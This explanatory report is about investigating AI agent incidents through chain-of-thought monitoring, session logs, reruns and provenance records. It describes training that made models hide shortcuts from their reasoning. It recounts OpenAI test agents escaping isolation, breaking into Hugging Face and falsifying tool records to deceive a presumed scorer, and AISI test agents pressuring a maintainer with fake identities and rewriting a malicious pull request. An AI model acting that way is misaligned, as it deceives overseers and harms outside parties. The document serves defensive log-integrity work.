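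A model can leave out a cause without intending to hide it. It does a great deal of calculation for every token, and none of that calculation appears as text. If the choice of library is easy for the model, it may pick one without mentioning the alternatives. A habit from training may also influence the choice without appearing in the text.

Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning some of its actions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a good score without doing the task as intended. During the run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

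Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% rarer. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. If the 26% reflects the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of which the reasoning did not mention, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of which it did not mention. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

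Reasoning that mentions no shortcut is therefore weaker evidence than reasoning that mentions one. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50% probability that a run involved a shortcut, and assumes that the model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. If the model fails to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it takes, reasoning that mentions none lowers the probability to 0.112 / 1.112, or about 10%. If it fails to mention 36.4%, the probability falls only to about 27%. The log looks the same in both cases, and the customer seldom knows which rate applies to the model.

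Such accidents don't always do measurable damage. OpenAI also graded some models' written reasoning by mistake and concluded that this was unlikely to have made them much harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is an outside assessment of OpenAI's evidence. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

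### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Written reasoning may become less informative even if nobody penalises it. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues studied two abilities that make reasoning harder to monitor: solving problems without writing out the steps, and controlling what the written steps contain.

The researchers found that models get better at working without written steps when their basic training improves. Perplexity measures this training and is lower when a model predicts unseen text more accurately. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts, can make it better at controlling its reasoning, and so can training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI calls the abilities to work without written steps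 and to control reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects supporting results, which show a strong correlation between lower perplexity and a model's ability to work without written reasoning. The post also mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes text through some of the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more calculation before it writes anything.

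Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers had noticed that Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's own tests support this. The company acknowledges, in a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models in general are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

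Developers may be able to reverse some of this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this as mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. They tried the training on three models whose reasoning had become less useful, for instance because of training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

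However, a reader may be able to predict an agent's output from its reasoning without learning why the agent produced it. If an agent writes "I will now install this library", the reader knows what it will do next, but not whether a guide prompted the choice. An investigator needs the reason more than the prediction, because the log already shows the installation.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. The conditions form a chain, so if several indicators worsen together, the one earliest in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. The indicators could help an investigator decide how much weight to give a model's reasoning, though they would describe the model in general and not the run under investigation.

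### What providers show their customers

A session log can contain only the reasoning that the model's provider returns. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the providers' documentation and found three arrangements in May 2026.

| Provider | What customers could see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, depending on the setting. The default for Fable, Mythos and Mythos Preview was nothing. |
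| Google | The model's thinking, displayed beside the response in the Agent Studio console of its cloud service |
| OpenAI | A summary and the number of reasoning tokens, but not the reasoning itself |

A log's reasoning field can be empty for several reasons. The provider may have withheld the text, or the harness may have failed to save it. The model may also have written no reasoning, since one of Anthropic's settings lets it decide when to think and how much. OpenAI's count of reasoning tokens removes some of the doubt. If the log records 4,000 reasoning tokens but only a two-sentence summary, an investigator knows that most of the reasoning is missing.

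Someone debugging an agent can read its reasoning in the console, but an investigator four weeks later can read it only if the company saved it to a log.

Providers hold this text back partly to guard against distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. Detailed reasoning is especially useful for that. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats protecting exact reasoning traces as a cybersecurity matter and lists resistance to "reasoning extraction" among the things the company measures. This protection also leaves customers with less evidence about their own agents.

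### When an AI summarises the log

Few people want to read several hundred events, so a company may ask a model to summarise the session log. Bhave and colleagues built two test cases for TMAP8, one with Claude Code and one with OpenAI's Codex. They stored the raw session logs, linked them to the project's version history, and had an AI write readable summaries. The summaries "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making in notable ways".

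The paper doesn't count these distortions, and two test cases are too few to show how common they are. The order limiter illustrates the risk. "The agent evaluated several libraries and selected a well-maintained one" would be a fair summary of a long session, but it would omit the guide, present the agent's stated reason as fact and perhaps exaggerate how many alternatives the agent considered. It would also be a summary of a summary if the provider had already summarised the reasoning.

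Bhave and colleagues suggest using the project's instruction file to tell the agent to preserve critical decisions and important prompts. This may help, although the same agents sometimes overlooked instructions in that file. For anything essential, they put more trust in automated checks, such as a script that copies the raw log into every commit.

To save space, they also suggest keeping full logs of recent work and simplified versions of older ones. That suits routine maintenance better than security investigations. If somebody discovers the vulnerability in the order limiter's library after eight months, only the simplified log may remain, and whoever simplified it couldn't have known that the choice of library would matter. A summary does less harm as an index to the full log, with each sentence linked to the events it describes.

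### Why a second run may take another path

An investigator who doubts the agent's stated reason could give it the same task again, but the agent might choose another library for reasons unrelated to the guide.

An agent may make different choices when it is rerun, partly because of sampling. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If an agent makes 200 choices in a session, and each has a 99% chance of matching the original run, the chance that all 200 match is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%. Developers can make the software always pick the most probable token, but hosted models may still give different answers to the same request, partly because of tiny rounding differences in how servers process it. Bhave and colleagues warn that even the same version of a model may not reproduce its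 output. They see little value in putting models under version control, but recommend recording which version worked on each commit.

The provider may also have replaced or withdrawn the model, and the new one may never have shared the original's preference for the library.

Packages change too. If the investigator repeats the billing repair after four weeks, npm may install newer versions of the 14 packages, and the registry may have deleted the malicious one. The old lock file would restore the packages that the project had before the repair, but it wouldn't pin the versions of the new ones, because the agent's install command chose those.

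The rest of the agent's environment is just as hard to restore. Somebody may have rewritten the guide or edited the issue that described the task, and a web search will return different pages. A service that was down during the original run may be working again, in which case the agent won't see the error it reacted to.

Investigators can avoid some of these problems by playing back the recorded results of the agent's tools, so that the model receives the same files, errors and web pages as before. This works until the agent runs a command it didn't run the first time, because there is no recorded result to play back. Investigators must then run the command for real, invent a result or stop.

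Engineers can also play back the model's recorded replies and let the harness respond to them. This can show, for instance, whether a new rule would have blocked the installation. It can't show why the model requested the installation, because the model makes no choices during playback.

### What TRACE records

Hagar built a tool called TRACE (unrelated to TRACE v0.2, a format for evidence about agents) for comparing repeated runs. It uses Pi, an open-source harness, and lets a researcher change one component at a time, such as the model, the instructions, the tools or the agent's memory of its user.

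| Possible reason for a difference | What TRACE does about it |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Repeats each set-up as often as the researcher specifies |
| A change of model | Records the model requested and the model the provider reports; can run the set-ups in random order |
| Text the model received | Records the system prompt, the full context before each call and the request as sent |
| Tools | Records every tool's definition and every call; can return fixed results |
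| Memory | Records which memories the harness selected, how it worded them, and any changes |
| Files and local settings | Starts each run in an empty workspace, ignores settings and skills on the researcher's machine, and records changes to files |
| The harness | Uses one fixed release of Pi |

The random order helps researchers separate the guide's effect from changes that happen over time. If a researcher ran all the tests with the guide on Monday and all those without it on Tuesday, and the provider updated the model overnight, any difference the update caused would look like an effect of the guide.

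Hagar tested TRACE outside software, on whether an agent's memory of its user affects the news sources it cites about the 2026 US midterm elections. Six models answered five questions ten times under each of ten conditions, for a total of 3,000 runs. Every model received the same search results. When the memory named a publisher the user liked to read, that publisher appeared among the first three sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often.

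One condition told the agent that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. This had no detectable effect, so adding a sentence to the context probably doesn't by itself explain the other results. Someone testing the guide could similarly use a control guide of about the same length that doesn't recommend any library.

The models also reacted differently to the same text. Claude Opus 5.5 cited misleading articles in 24% of its answers without a memory about distrust of the mainstream media, and in 54% with it. The three OpenAI models never cited those articles, with or without the memory. An investigator who reruns a task on a replacement model could therefore find that a document had no effect, even though it strongly influenced the original model.

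Hagar warns that results from Pi may not apply to commercial products such as Claude Code, which have their own instructions and tools. Companies can log much of the same information from their own harness, but a customer can't always see everything a commercial harness adds to the context.

### An invented rerun test

As a hypothetical example, suppose the person investigating the order limiter has the original model, a copy of the repository from that day and the recorded search results. They run the task 100 times in an isolated environment, where the agent can't publish or delete anything real. The agent's context contains the guide in 50 randomly chosen runs, and a similar guide without the recommendation in the other 50.

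| | Runs | Runs in which the agent picked the library | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the guide | 50 | 41 | 0.82 |
| Without the guide | 50 | 12 | 0.24 |

The difference is 0.82 − 0.24 = 0.58, so the guide made the agent pick the library 58 percentage points more often. Another 100 runs would give a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 50 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 50) ≈ 0.081

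and the approximate 95% interval is 0.58 ± 1.96 × 0.081, or 0.42 to 0.74. Since the whole interval is well above zero, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. A smaller test would say much less. With ten runs of each kind, and the agent picking the library in eight and two of them, the same formula gives an interval from 0.25 to 0.95.

This is good evidence that the guide influences the agent on average, but it doesn't show that the guide caused the choice in the original run. The agent also picked the library in 12 of the 50 runs without the guide, so the original run might have ended the same way without it.

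The figures do put limits on that possibility. If the observed shares are exactly right, the agent picks the library in 82 of 100 runs with the guide, and would have picked it in 24 of the same runs without the guide. At one extreme, all 24 are among the 82, and the other 58, or 71% of the 82, depended on the guide. At the other extreme, the guide put the agent off the library in 18 of the 24. The agent would then have picked the library anyway in only six of the 82, and the other 76, or 93%, depended on the guide. So if the original run resembled the test runs, the chance that the guide was necessary for its choice is between 71% and 93%. Uncertainty about the two shares makes the true range wider.

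That would justify correcting the guide, but it might not justify blaming the person who wrote it, because in up to 29% of such cases the agent would have picked the library anyway. More runs would make the two shares more precise, but they would never show whether the agent would have picked the library anyway in the original run.

The guide may also have worked only in combination with something else. If the project's instruction file includes an instruction to follow the documentation, removing that instruction might reduce the guide's effect as much as removing the guide would. To find out, the investigator would need runs with both the guide and the instruction, with each one alone, and with neither.

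The investigator also has to suspect the guide before testing it. Without a specific suspicion, an investigator could test every document the agent read, but at the usual 5% threshold, testing 20 documents that have no influence would produce one false alarm on average. Hagar corrected for this statistically when making several comparisons. Written reasoning can help even when it is incomplete, because if it mentions the guide in passing, the investigator knows to test that document first.

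### Finding the agent that caused a failure

When several agents share a job, the investigator also has to work out which agent's decision to examine. Researchers have tried to automate this by giving a model the log of a failed job and asking it to name the agent and the step at fault.

In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark for identifying which agent and which step caused a failure, based on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, people marked the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. The study's best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Later that year, *Abduct, Act, Predict* had the model propose a correction and predict whether the job would then have succeeded. This method found the right step in about 47% of failures from automatically generated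 systems and 29% of those from hand-built ones. Current models can probably do better, since these results predate them.

A success rate of 29% is far too low for assigning blame, but it is useful for deciding where to look first, because a random guess in a log of 50 steps would be right only 2% of the time.

The benchmark's definition of fault is also a simplification. In the earlier case, one agent wrongly reports that the billing service's token needs write access, and a second agent makes the edit. The edit wouldn't have happened if the first agent had reported the error correctly or if the second had checked the claim. Under the definition, the first agent is at fault because its mistake came earlier. A company deciding what to fix may care more about the second, which had permission to edit the workflow file and could have caught other agents' mistakes as well.

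Investigators can test such judgements with reruns too. They would restore the state just before a suspected mistake, replace the wrong report with a correct one, and run the agents from that point many times. If the agents now rarely make the dangerous edit, the wrong report helped cause it. Investigators could then restore the wrong report, tell the second agent to check every claim about permissions, and see whether that prevents the edit as well.

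Some failures come from a missing step rather than a faulty one. In the sepsis task that Srinivasan and colleagues gave to teams of agents, much of the harm came from tests that nobody ran on the finished program. Each coder's log could still contain a series of reasonable actions. To find the cause, an investigator would have to know which check was missing and decide which agent should have done it. The log can show which agent was responsible only if someone assigned the check beforehand.

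## Can the logs themselves be trusted?

Before investigators rerun a task or assign blame, they need to know the log is right. Logs can go wrong in four ways, shown here for the billing repair.

| Failure | By accident | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Missing event | The installation script contacts a server, but the build log keeps only printed text | An agent moves its work to a system that nobody logs |
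| False entry | The harness logs the package version it requested but receives another | An agent makes a tool report an invented result |
| Altered entry | A program that removes passwords from old logs also removes part of a command | Someone changes "write" to "read" in the record of the permission edit |
| Deleted entry | The build log reaches its 90-day limit | Someone removes the last hour of the session log |

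All four can happen by accident, and a gap looks the same whether a crash or a person caused it. A plausible false entry is more suspicious, but it can also be accidental, as the wrong package version shows.

### Agents that falsified their own records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Many of the 898 tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model has ever solved 198 of them. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

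The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they installed software from the same internal package repository, and some discovered they could leave messages in it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

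Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts (the session logs) and disqualify them for cheating, so they put a lot of effort into deceiving it. OpenAI ran no such check. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts.

The agents succeeded in falsifying new entries. At first they could only add invented text to a tool's real output. Later they could replace the output, and eventually an agent could appear to run one command while running another. Changing old entries was harder. Agents edited the log files they could reach inside their containers, the isolated environments where they ran, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts by a different mechanism. The investigators found no case in which an agent had changed an earlier entry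 in a transcript, though they couldn't rule it out.

### What the 7% figure measures

Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. This rate can't be applied to all of OpenAI's agents, because the transcripts were not a random sample. Of the transcripts, 1,196 came from a search for agents that had used the main message board, where most of the falsification techniques spread. The rest came from a search for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so if no agents outside the sample falsified anything, the overall rate would be below 1%.

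The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for tampering, then analysed what it flagged. In one case, the agent appeared to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The agent then wrote excitedly in its reasoning that the trick had worked. The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, so a transcript could contain both a false entry and an admission that it was false.

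All the falsified records they found were small tests of this sort. The count of 96 is probably too low, because an earlier search for deception missed the falsification altogether and the later one missed some known cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board. Subtler falsification would be harder to find, although an agent had to prepare the trick with actions that did appear in its transcript.

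OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the outside investigators' finding that falsified outputs appeared in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use different records from those transcripts, but its report doesn't explain the difference. The two reports came out on the same day, and the investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's beforehand.

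### Measuring the gaps

Accidents probably removed more from these transcripts than the agents did. When a container reset, the latest part of its agent's transcript disappeared. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board is missing for this reason. Other transcripts ended too early. Some agents tried to trigger a reset to erase evidence. The investigators saw no sign that any succeeded, but a successful attempt could also have erased the record of the attempt.

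To estimate how much was missing from the logs, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and had an AI search the logs for the action that wrote each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript had already ended | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased the action | 2 |
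| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for other reasons | 1 |
| Found a likely script, but not the moment it sent the message | 1 |
| Did not find the agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, one more than the number of messages, and the report doesn't explain why. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their sample wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The first figure is less certain than it sounds, because one failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%. The method also can't detect events missing from both records.

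The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error of that size could reverse the apparent order of an approval and the action it was supposed to permit.

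### What Hugging Face's records showed

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes more than 17,000 recorded events and identifies the attacker as an autonomous AI system, but does not identify the model behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

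On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about the company's own systems. OpenAI staff then found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package repository and the same outside storage account. These shared details allowed the two companies to connect their records.

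Hugging Face later published a longer timeline, summarized in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over, then matched them with its own platform's logs. The agents could therefore have altered the evidence for much of the timeline. The platform's logs provide a check on the part that took place at Hugging Face.

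| | Agents' transcripts | Hugging Face's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Individual agents, and the model each one used | An AI system, with its model unknown at first |
| What happened | Commands, replies and messages between agents | Actions on the outside machine and their effects at Hugging Face |
| When | Start and end times, with the rest estimated | Times from the recovered logs |
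| Why | Written reasoning, mostly about the scorer | An inference that the agent wanted the test's solutions |

The two sets of records suggest different motives. Hugging Face inferred that the attack was an attempt to steal the solutions. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classified about 60% as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail, and the two motives overlapped. Still, Hugging Face could hardly have discovered the interest in the scorer from its own logs, because a file request looks the same whatever its purpose.

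Even accounts based on the same company's data can differ. OpenAI and outside investigators (Wijk and colleagues) both report that an agent found working Hugging Face credentials at about 9:40 on 10 July, but OpenAI counts 14 of them and the investigators mention two. The files that the agents left in public are another source of evidence. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, draws on more than 500 of them.

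OpenAI had records of trouble before the attack. On 27 June, its monitoring detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and noticed the improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI's report says that leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't recognised the significance of the messages, a problem that a more secure log would not have fixed.

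### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI decided which dates and questions the outside investigators could cover. They worked on its premises for six days and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. They couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators state that OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals they mark. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

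Critics objected that an investigation isn't independent if the company being investigated sets the limits, can edit the report and decides whether to invite the investigators back. They also objected to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this criticism. They write that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

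The AI analysis was necessary in practice because many transcripts were millions of tokens long, but it was unreliable. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to open a malicious pull request in a private Hugging Face repository, with a title and commit message that described routine diagnostics. The AI's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

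The first 285 or so transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators asked for a fuller set and received it for their third visit. They made their most important finding about the logs, that agents had falsified tool records, only after receiving this set.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

A second incident in July 2026 occurred while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

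In the most serious case, an agent opened a pull request containing malicious code in an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. On GitHub, the author of an unmerged pull request can rewrite its description and replace its commits, so later visitors may not see what the first reviewer saw.

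The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public was also suspicious of it and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI noticed separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The activity had begun on 25 July. Staff reviewed the agent's actions, found the pull request and stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

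The agent's edits changed what people could see on GitHub, but AISI still had its network alert and the transcripts of all 122 runs. It searched the transcripts with automated tools, and experts analysed them by hand. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind, which protected other users but makes AISI's account harder for outsiders to check.

One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. As a result, only the transcripts can show which run was using an account at a given time.

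AISI ran the test under unusual conditions. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and it didn't tell them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its task, though agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI can't yet say how far the agents believed the scenario was fictional. The test is evidence that an agent can alter a public record to avoid suspicion, but it doesn't measure how often coding agents do so in ordinary work.

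### How a hash chain exposes later changes

One defence against altered and deleted entries is a hash chain. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function, nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

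Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. Similarly, each Git commit's identifier depends on the identifier of the commit before it.

A simple made-up function shows how this works. It gives each letter its position in the alphabet (a is 1, z is 26) and adds up the values of the letters in the entry. It then multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry's total, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so the function uses 0.

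Suppose the log of the billing repair has three one-word entries: "install" for the install command, "write" for the new permission and "test" for the test run. Their totals are 87, 75 and 64. Later, someone changes "write" to "read", which has a total of 28.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| install | 7 × 0 + 87 = 87, so 087 | 087 |
| write, changed to read | 7 × 87 + 75 = 684 | 7 × 87 + 28 = 637 |
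| test | 7 × 684 + 64 = 4,852, so 852 | 7 × 637 + 64 = 4,523, so 523 |

If the log still contains the old fingerprints, anyone who recalculates them will get 637 for the second entry, where the log has 684. Replacing the 684 with 637 only moves the mismatch to the third entry. Removing the second entry can also be detected, because "test" would then follow "install" and have the fingerprint 7 × 87 + 64 = 673 instead of 852.

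However, someone who can edit the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint after the change. The log would then end in 523 and pass the check. Deleting the last entry is easier, because the remaining two already form a valid chain that ends in 684. An investigator can detect either change only if the original final fingerprint, 852, is also stored somewhere the editor can't reach.

If the company saves that outside copy only once an hour, someone could rewrite or remove up to an hour of recent entries without breaking the chain.

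A hash chain can't detect an event that nobody recorded. If the malicious script sends a secret to a server and no log entry mentions it, the three fingerprints are still correct. The chain also can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the harness had written "read" when the agent set the permission to "write", the log would have ended in 523 from the beginning, and every later check would have passed. A hash chain would likewise have preserved the falsified tool records in the 96 transcripts without flagging them.

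The function in the example gives no protection, because an attacker could replace "write" with any other word whose letters add up to 75. Real systems use much stronger functions, such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints.

### Where to collect the record

A hash chain can't correct a false entry, so the source of each entry matters. A company can record an agent's activity in at least four places.

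| Collection point | What it can record | What it misses | How an agent could interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompts, reasoning, tool calls and reported results | What a command did in the background | By tampering with the software that runs its commands |
| Network or tool boundary | Destinations, times, amounts of data and requests to outside tools | Work inside the machine, and often encrypted content | By taking over the boundary or finding a way around it |
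| Operating system | Programs started, files changed and connections opened | The task and the reasons | By gaining administrator rights on the machine |
| Receiving service | The requests that arrived and their effects | Everything before the request, and often which agent sent it | By breaking into the service |

Of these, only the harness records the task and the agent's reasoning, so the others can't replace it. But its record often depends on what the agent's environment reports back, which the OpenAI agents falsified. An operating system record made outside the agent's control could have shown which command really ran. In the billing example, it could also show the installation script starting and opening a connection, even though the script printed nothing.

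A network record can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for, as it did at AISI. It is less useful when an agent misuses a connection that the company allows. OpenAI's agents communicated by posting messages in a package repository, which they could do with the permissions they needed to install software. A list of network destinations would have shown a test agent contacting its package repository, which is normal.

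The receiving service's records are usually the hardest for an agent to influence, because another team or company runs the service. They could show that the billing service's token changed the code, whatever the session log contains. However, they may not identify the agent that acted. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded events but could not tell which model was behind them.

None of the four collection points is safe in every case. According to OpenAI, its agents gained administrator rights on the virtual machine around their test environment, took over the package repository that served as their gateway, and obtained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems. Counting the falsified tool records, they reached systems at all four points. Reaching a system doesn't necessarily mean altering its logs, but a log that shares a machine or an administrator password with the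 system it records may be compromised along with it. OpenAI has since started adding sensors on the host machines and a common standard of network and identity monitoring across its research systems.

Two records can check each other only if they come from separate sources. If the harness writes a session log and then copies it to a second server, the company has a backup, but any false entry in the log is also in the copy. An operating-system record of the same command might differ from the session log, and an investigator would then know where to look.

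### Keeping the agent away from the log

If an agent can edit the log store, it can change an entry and recalculate the chain. Digital signatures can prevent this, because a forger would need the private key to sign the new version. This protection fails if the agent can use the key, even without stealing it. If a signing program signs whatever the agent submits, the agent can get a valid signature on a false entry.

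In the OpenAI incident, agents obtained the key that the package repository used to sign administrator credentials, then forged a credential that the repository accepted. On 19 July, agents using a different model found the key material that the earlier agents had left in readable storage, and used it to regain administrator access. If agents stole a log's signing key in the same way, investigators would have to doubt every entry signed after the theft, and the earlier entries too unless someone had kept the fingerprints elsewhere.

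A safer design has a separate collector keep the log. The collector is a program with its own account on a machine the agent can't control. It numbers each event it receives, adds it to the chain and signs it. The agent's account can't read the key, request signatures or change stored entries. At short intervals, the collector sends the latest fingerprint to a system with a different administrator. Resetting the agent's container can't erase events the collector has already received, and a sudden stop in events from the container is visible.

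The company's staff could still alter the log if they control both the collector and the outside copy. This matters in a dispute because the company may be responsible for the harm. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts. If OpenAI had deposited fingerprints of its transcripts with an outside organisation each day, the investigators could have checked for later changes themselves.

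## How could a released change be linked to the agent runs behind it?

A trustworthy session log is of little use to an investigator who can't tell which release it belongs to. Months after the hypothetical order limiter went live, a company might hold thousands of session logs, only three of which concern that change. To find them, an investigator has to trace the released package to a commit, and then the commit to the sessions. Established formats cover the first step, and there are several proposals for the second, most of them from 2026.

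### What the established formats record

in-toto is an open framework for recording how software was produced. Whoever performs a step signs a record of it, so that a user can later check that the expected steps produced the package. in-toto also defines a general form for signed statements. Each statement has a subject, which is the item it describes, and a predicate, which contains the claims about that item. The subject is identified by its digest, another name for a fingerprint made with a hash function.

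SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses this form for build provenance. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the provenance covers the identity of the build system, its instructions and settings, and the digests of the dependencies it used. SLSA recommends its own provenance format but doesn't require it.

Signers used to have to guard a private key for years. Sigstore instead issues a short-lived key, ties it to an identity the signer already has, and records the signature in a public log. The two main formats for bills of materials are SPDX and CycloneDX.

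| Format | What it establishes | For the order limiter |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto | Which steps someone performed, and on what | The package went through the expected build and release steps |
| SLSA provenance | How a build system made the package | The build used commit `bf02510` and a certain set of dependencies |
| Sigstore | Which identity signed | The company's release workflow signed the package |
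| SPDX or CycloneDX | What the package contains | The vulnerable library is one of the components |

None of these records identifies the session in which the agent chose the library. A bill of materials can list an AI model as a component, but the entry doesn't show what the model did.

Version 1.2 of SLSA (2025) added a Source Track, which covers the writing and reviewing of code. At the track's second level, as SLSA's *Source* explains, the system that stores the code issues a signed statement for every new revision, recording the time, the person who made the change and the controls in force. If an agent uses a developer's account, the statement will name the developer rather than the agent. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants at an industry meeting in September 2025 discussed extending SLSA to cover agents' actions.

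### Commits that don't mention an agent

The simplest link is a note in the commit. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that agents can name themselves in the author field or add a line such as "Generated by: Claude", though Claude Code has a setting that turns these marks off.

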